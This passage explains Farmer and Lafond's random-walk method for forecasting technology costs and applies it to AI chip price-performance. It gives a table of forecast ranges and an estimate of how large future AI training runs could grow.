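A trend can drift even when no limit is in sight. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far cost trends drifted for 53 technologies. Like Nagy and colleagues, they made forecasts from past dates and compared them with later costs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, each using a few years of data.

The usual way to extrapolate Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of cost and treat each year's deviation from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

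$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost, *μ* is the average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. A forecast starts from the latest value rather than the earlier trend line, so an unusually good year leaves costs permanently lower than they would otherwise have been. Because shocks accumulate, forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

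For a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, the variance of the error is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict however much data they have. The second comes from not knowing the true trend. The forecast error from misjudging the yearly rate grows in proportion to *τ*, so its square grows with *τ*². With a short record, the second term soon becomes larger than the first.

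Farmer and Lafond found that actual errors were larger than this formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Adjusting for that nearly doubles the variance over ten years. The adjusted formula matched the errors well for forecasts up to 20 years ahead, though progress was slightly slower than predicted in the longest-range forecasts.

The table applies the adjusted formula to the price-performance of AI chips, assuming growth of 49% a year and Farmer and Lafond's value of *K* for transistors, 0.24. The third column is for a forecaster with 37 yearly changes in the data, as Farmer and Lafond had for transistors. The fourth is for a forecaster with nine yearly changes, which cover about the time between Nvidia's P100 and GB300. The fourth column is rougher because the formula is less accurate for short records.

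| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range, 37 yearly changes | 95% range, 9 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 0.9 to 2.4 | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| 5 | 7-fold | 1.7 to 32 | 1.0 to 54 |
| 10 | 54-fold | 6 to 510 | 1.8 to 1,600 |
| 20 | 2,900-fold | 84 to 100,000 | 8 to 1.1 million |

A forecast based only on the recent record of AI chips should therefore include the possibility that price-performance will less than double in ten years. A larger *K* would widen the range further, and is plausible because Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are usually more volatile.

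On Nordhaus's figures, a forecast made in 1985 by extrapolating the previous decade's slow growth would have been too low by a factor of about 190 by 1995. With ten years of data, the formula used for these bands gives a 95% band of only about 25-fold in either direction. That was the worst decade in Nordhaus's record for such a forecast, so the miss doesn't refute the method, but it suggests that the bands are not too wide.

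The table covers hardware alone. Farmer and Lafond's method doesn't forecast company budgets, but the spending ceiling roughly limits how much budgets can add. Growing from 0.6% to 10% of world output over ten years would multiply spending about 23-fold, including growth in output. Combined with the central forecast of 54-fold for hardware, this would raise annual purchases of computing power about 1,200-fold. Devoting all the world's chips to a single run for three months could make the largest run another 100 times as large, or about 120,000 times in total. Fivefold growth each year for ten years would make the largest run nearly ten million times as large.
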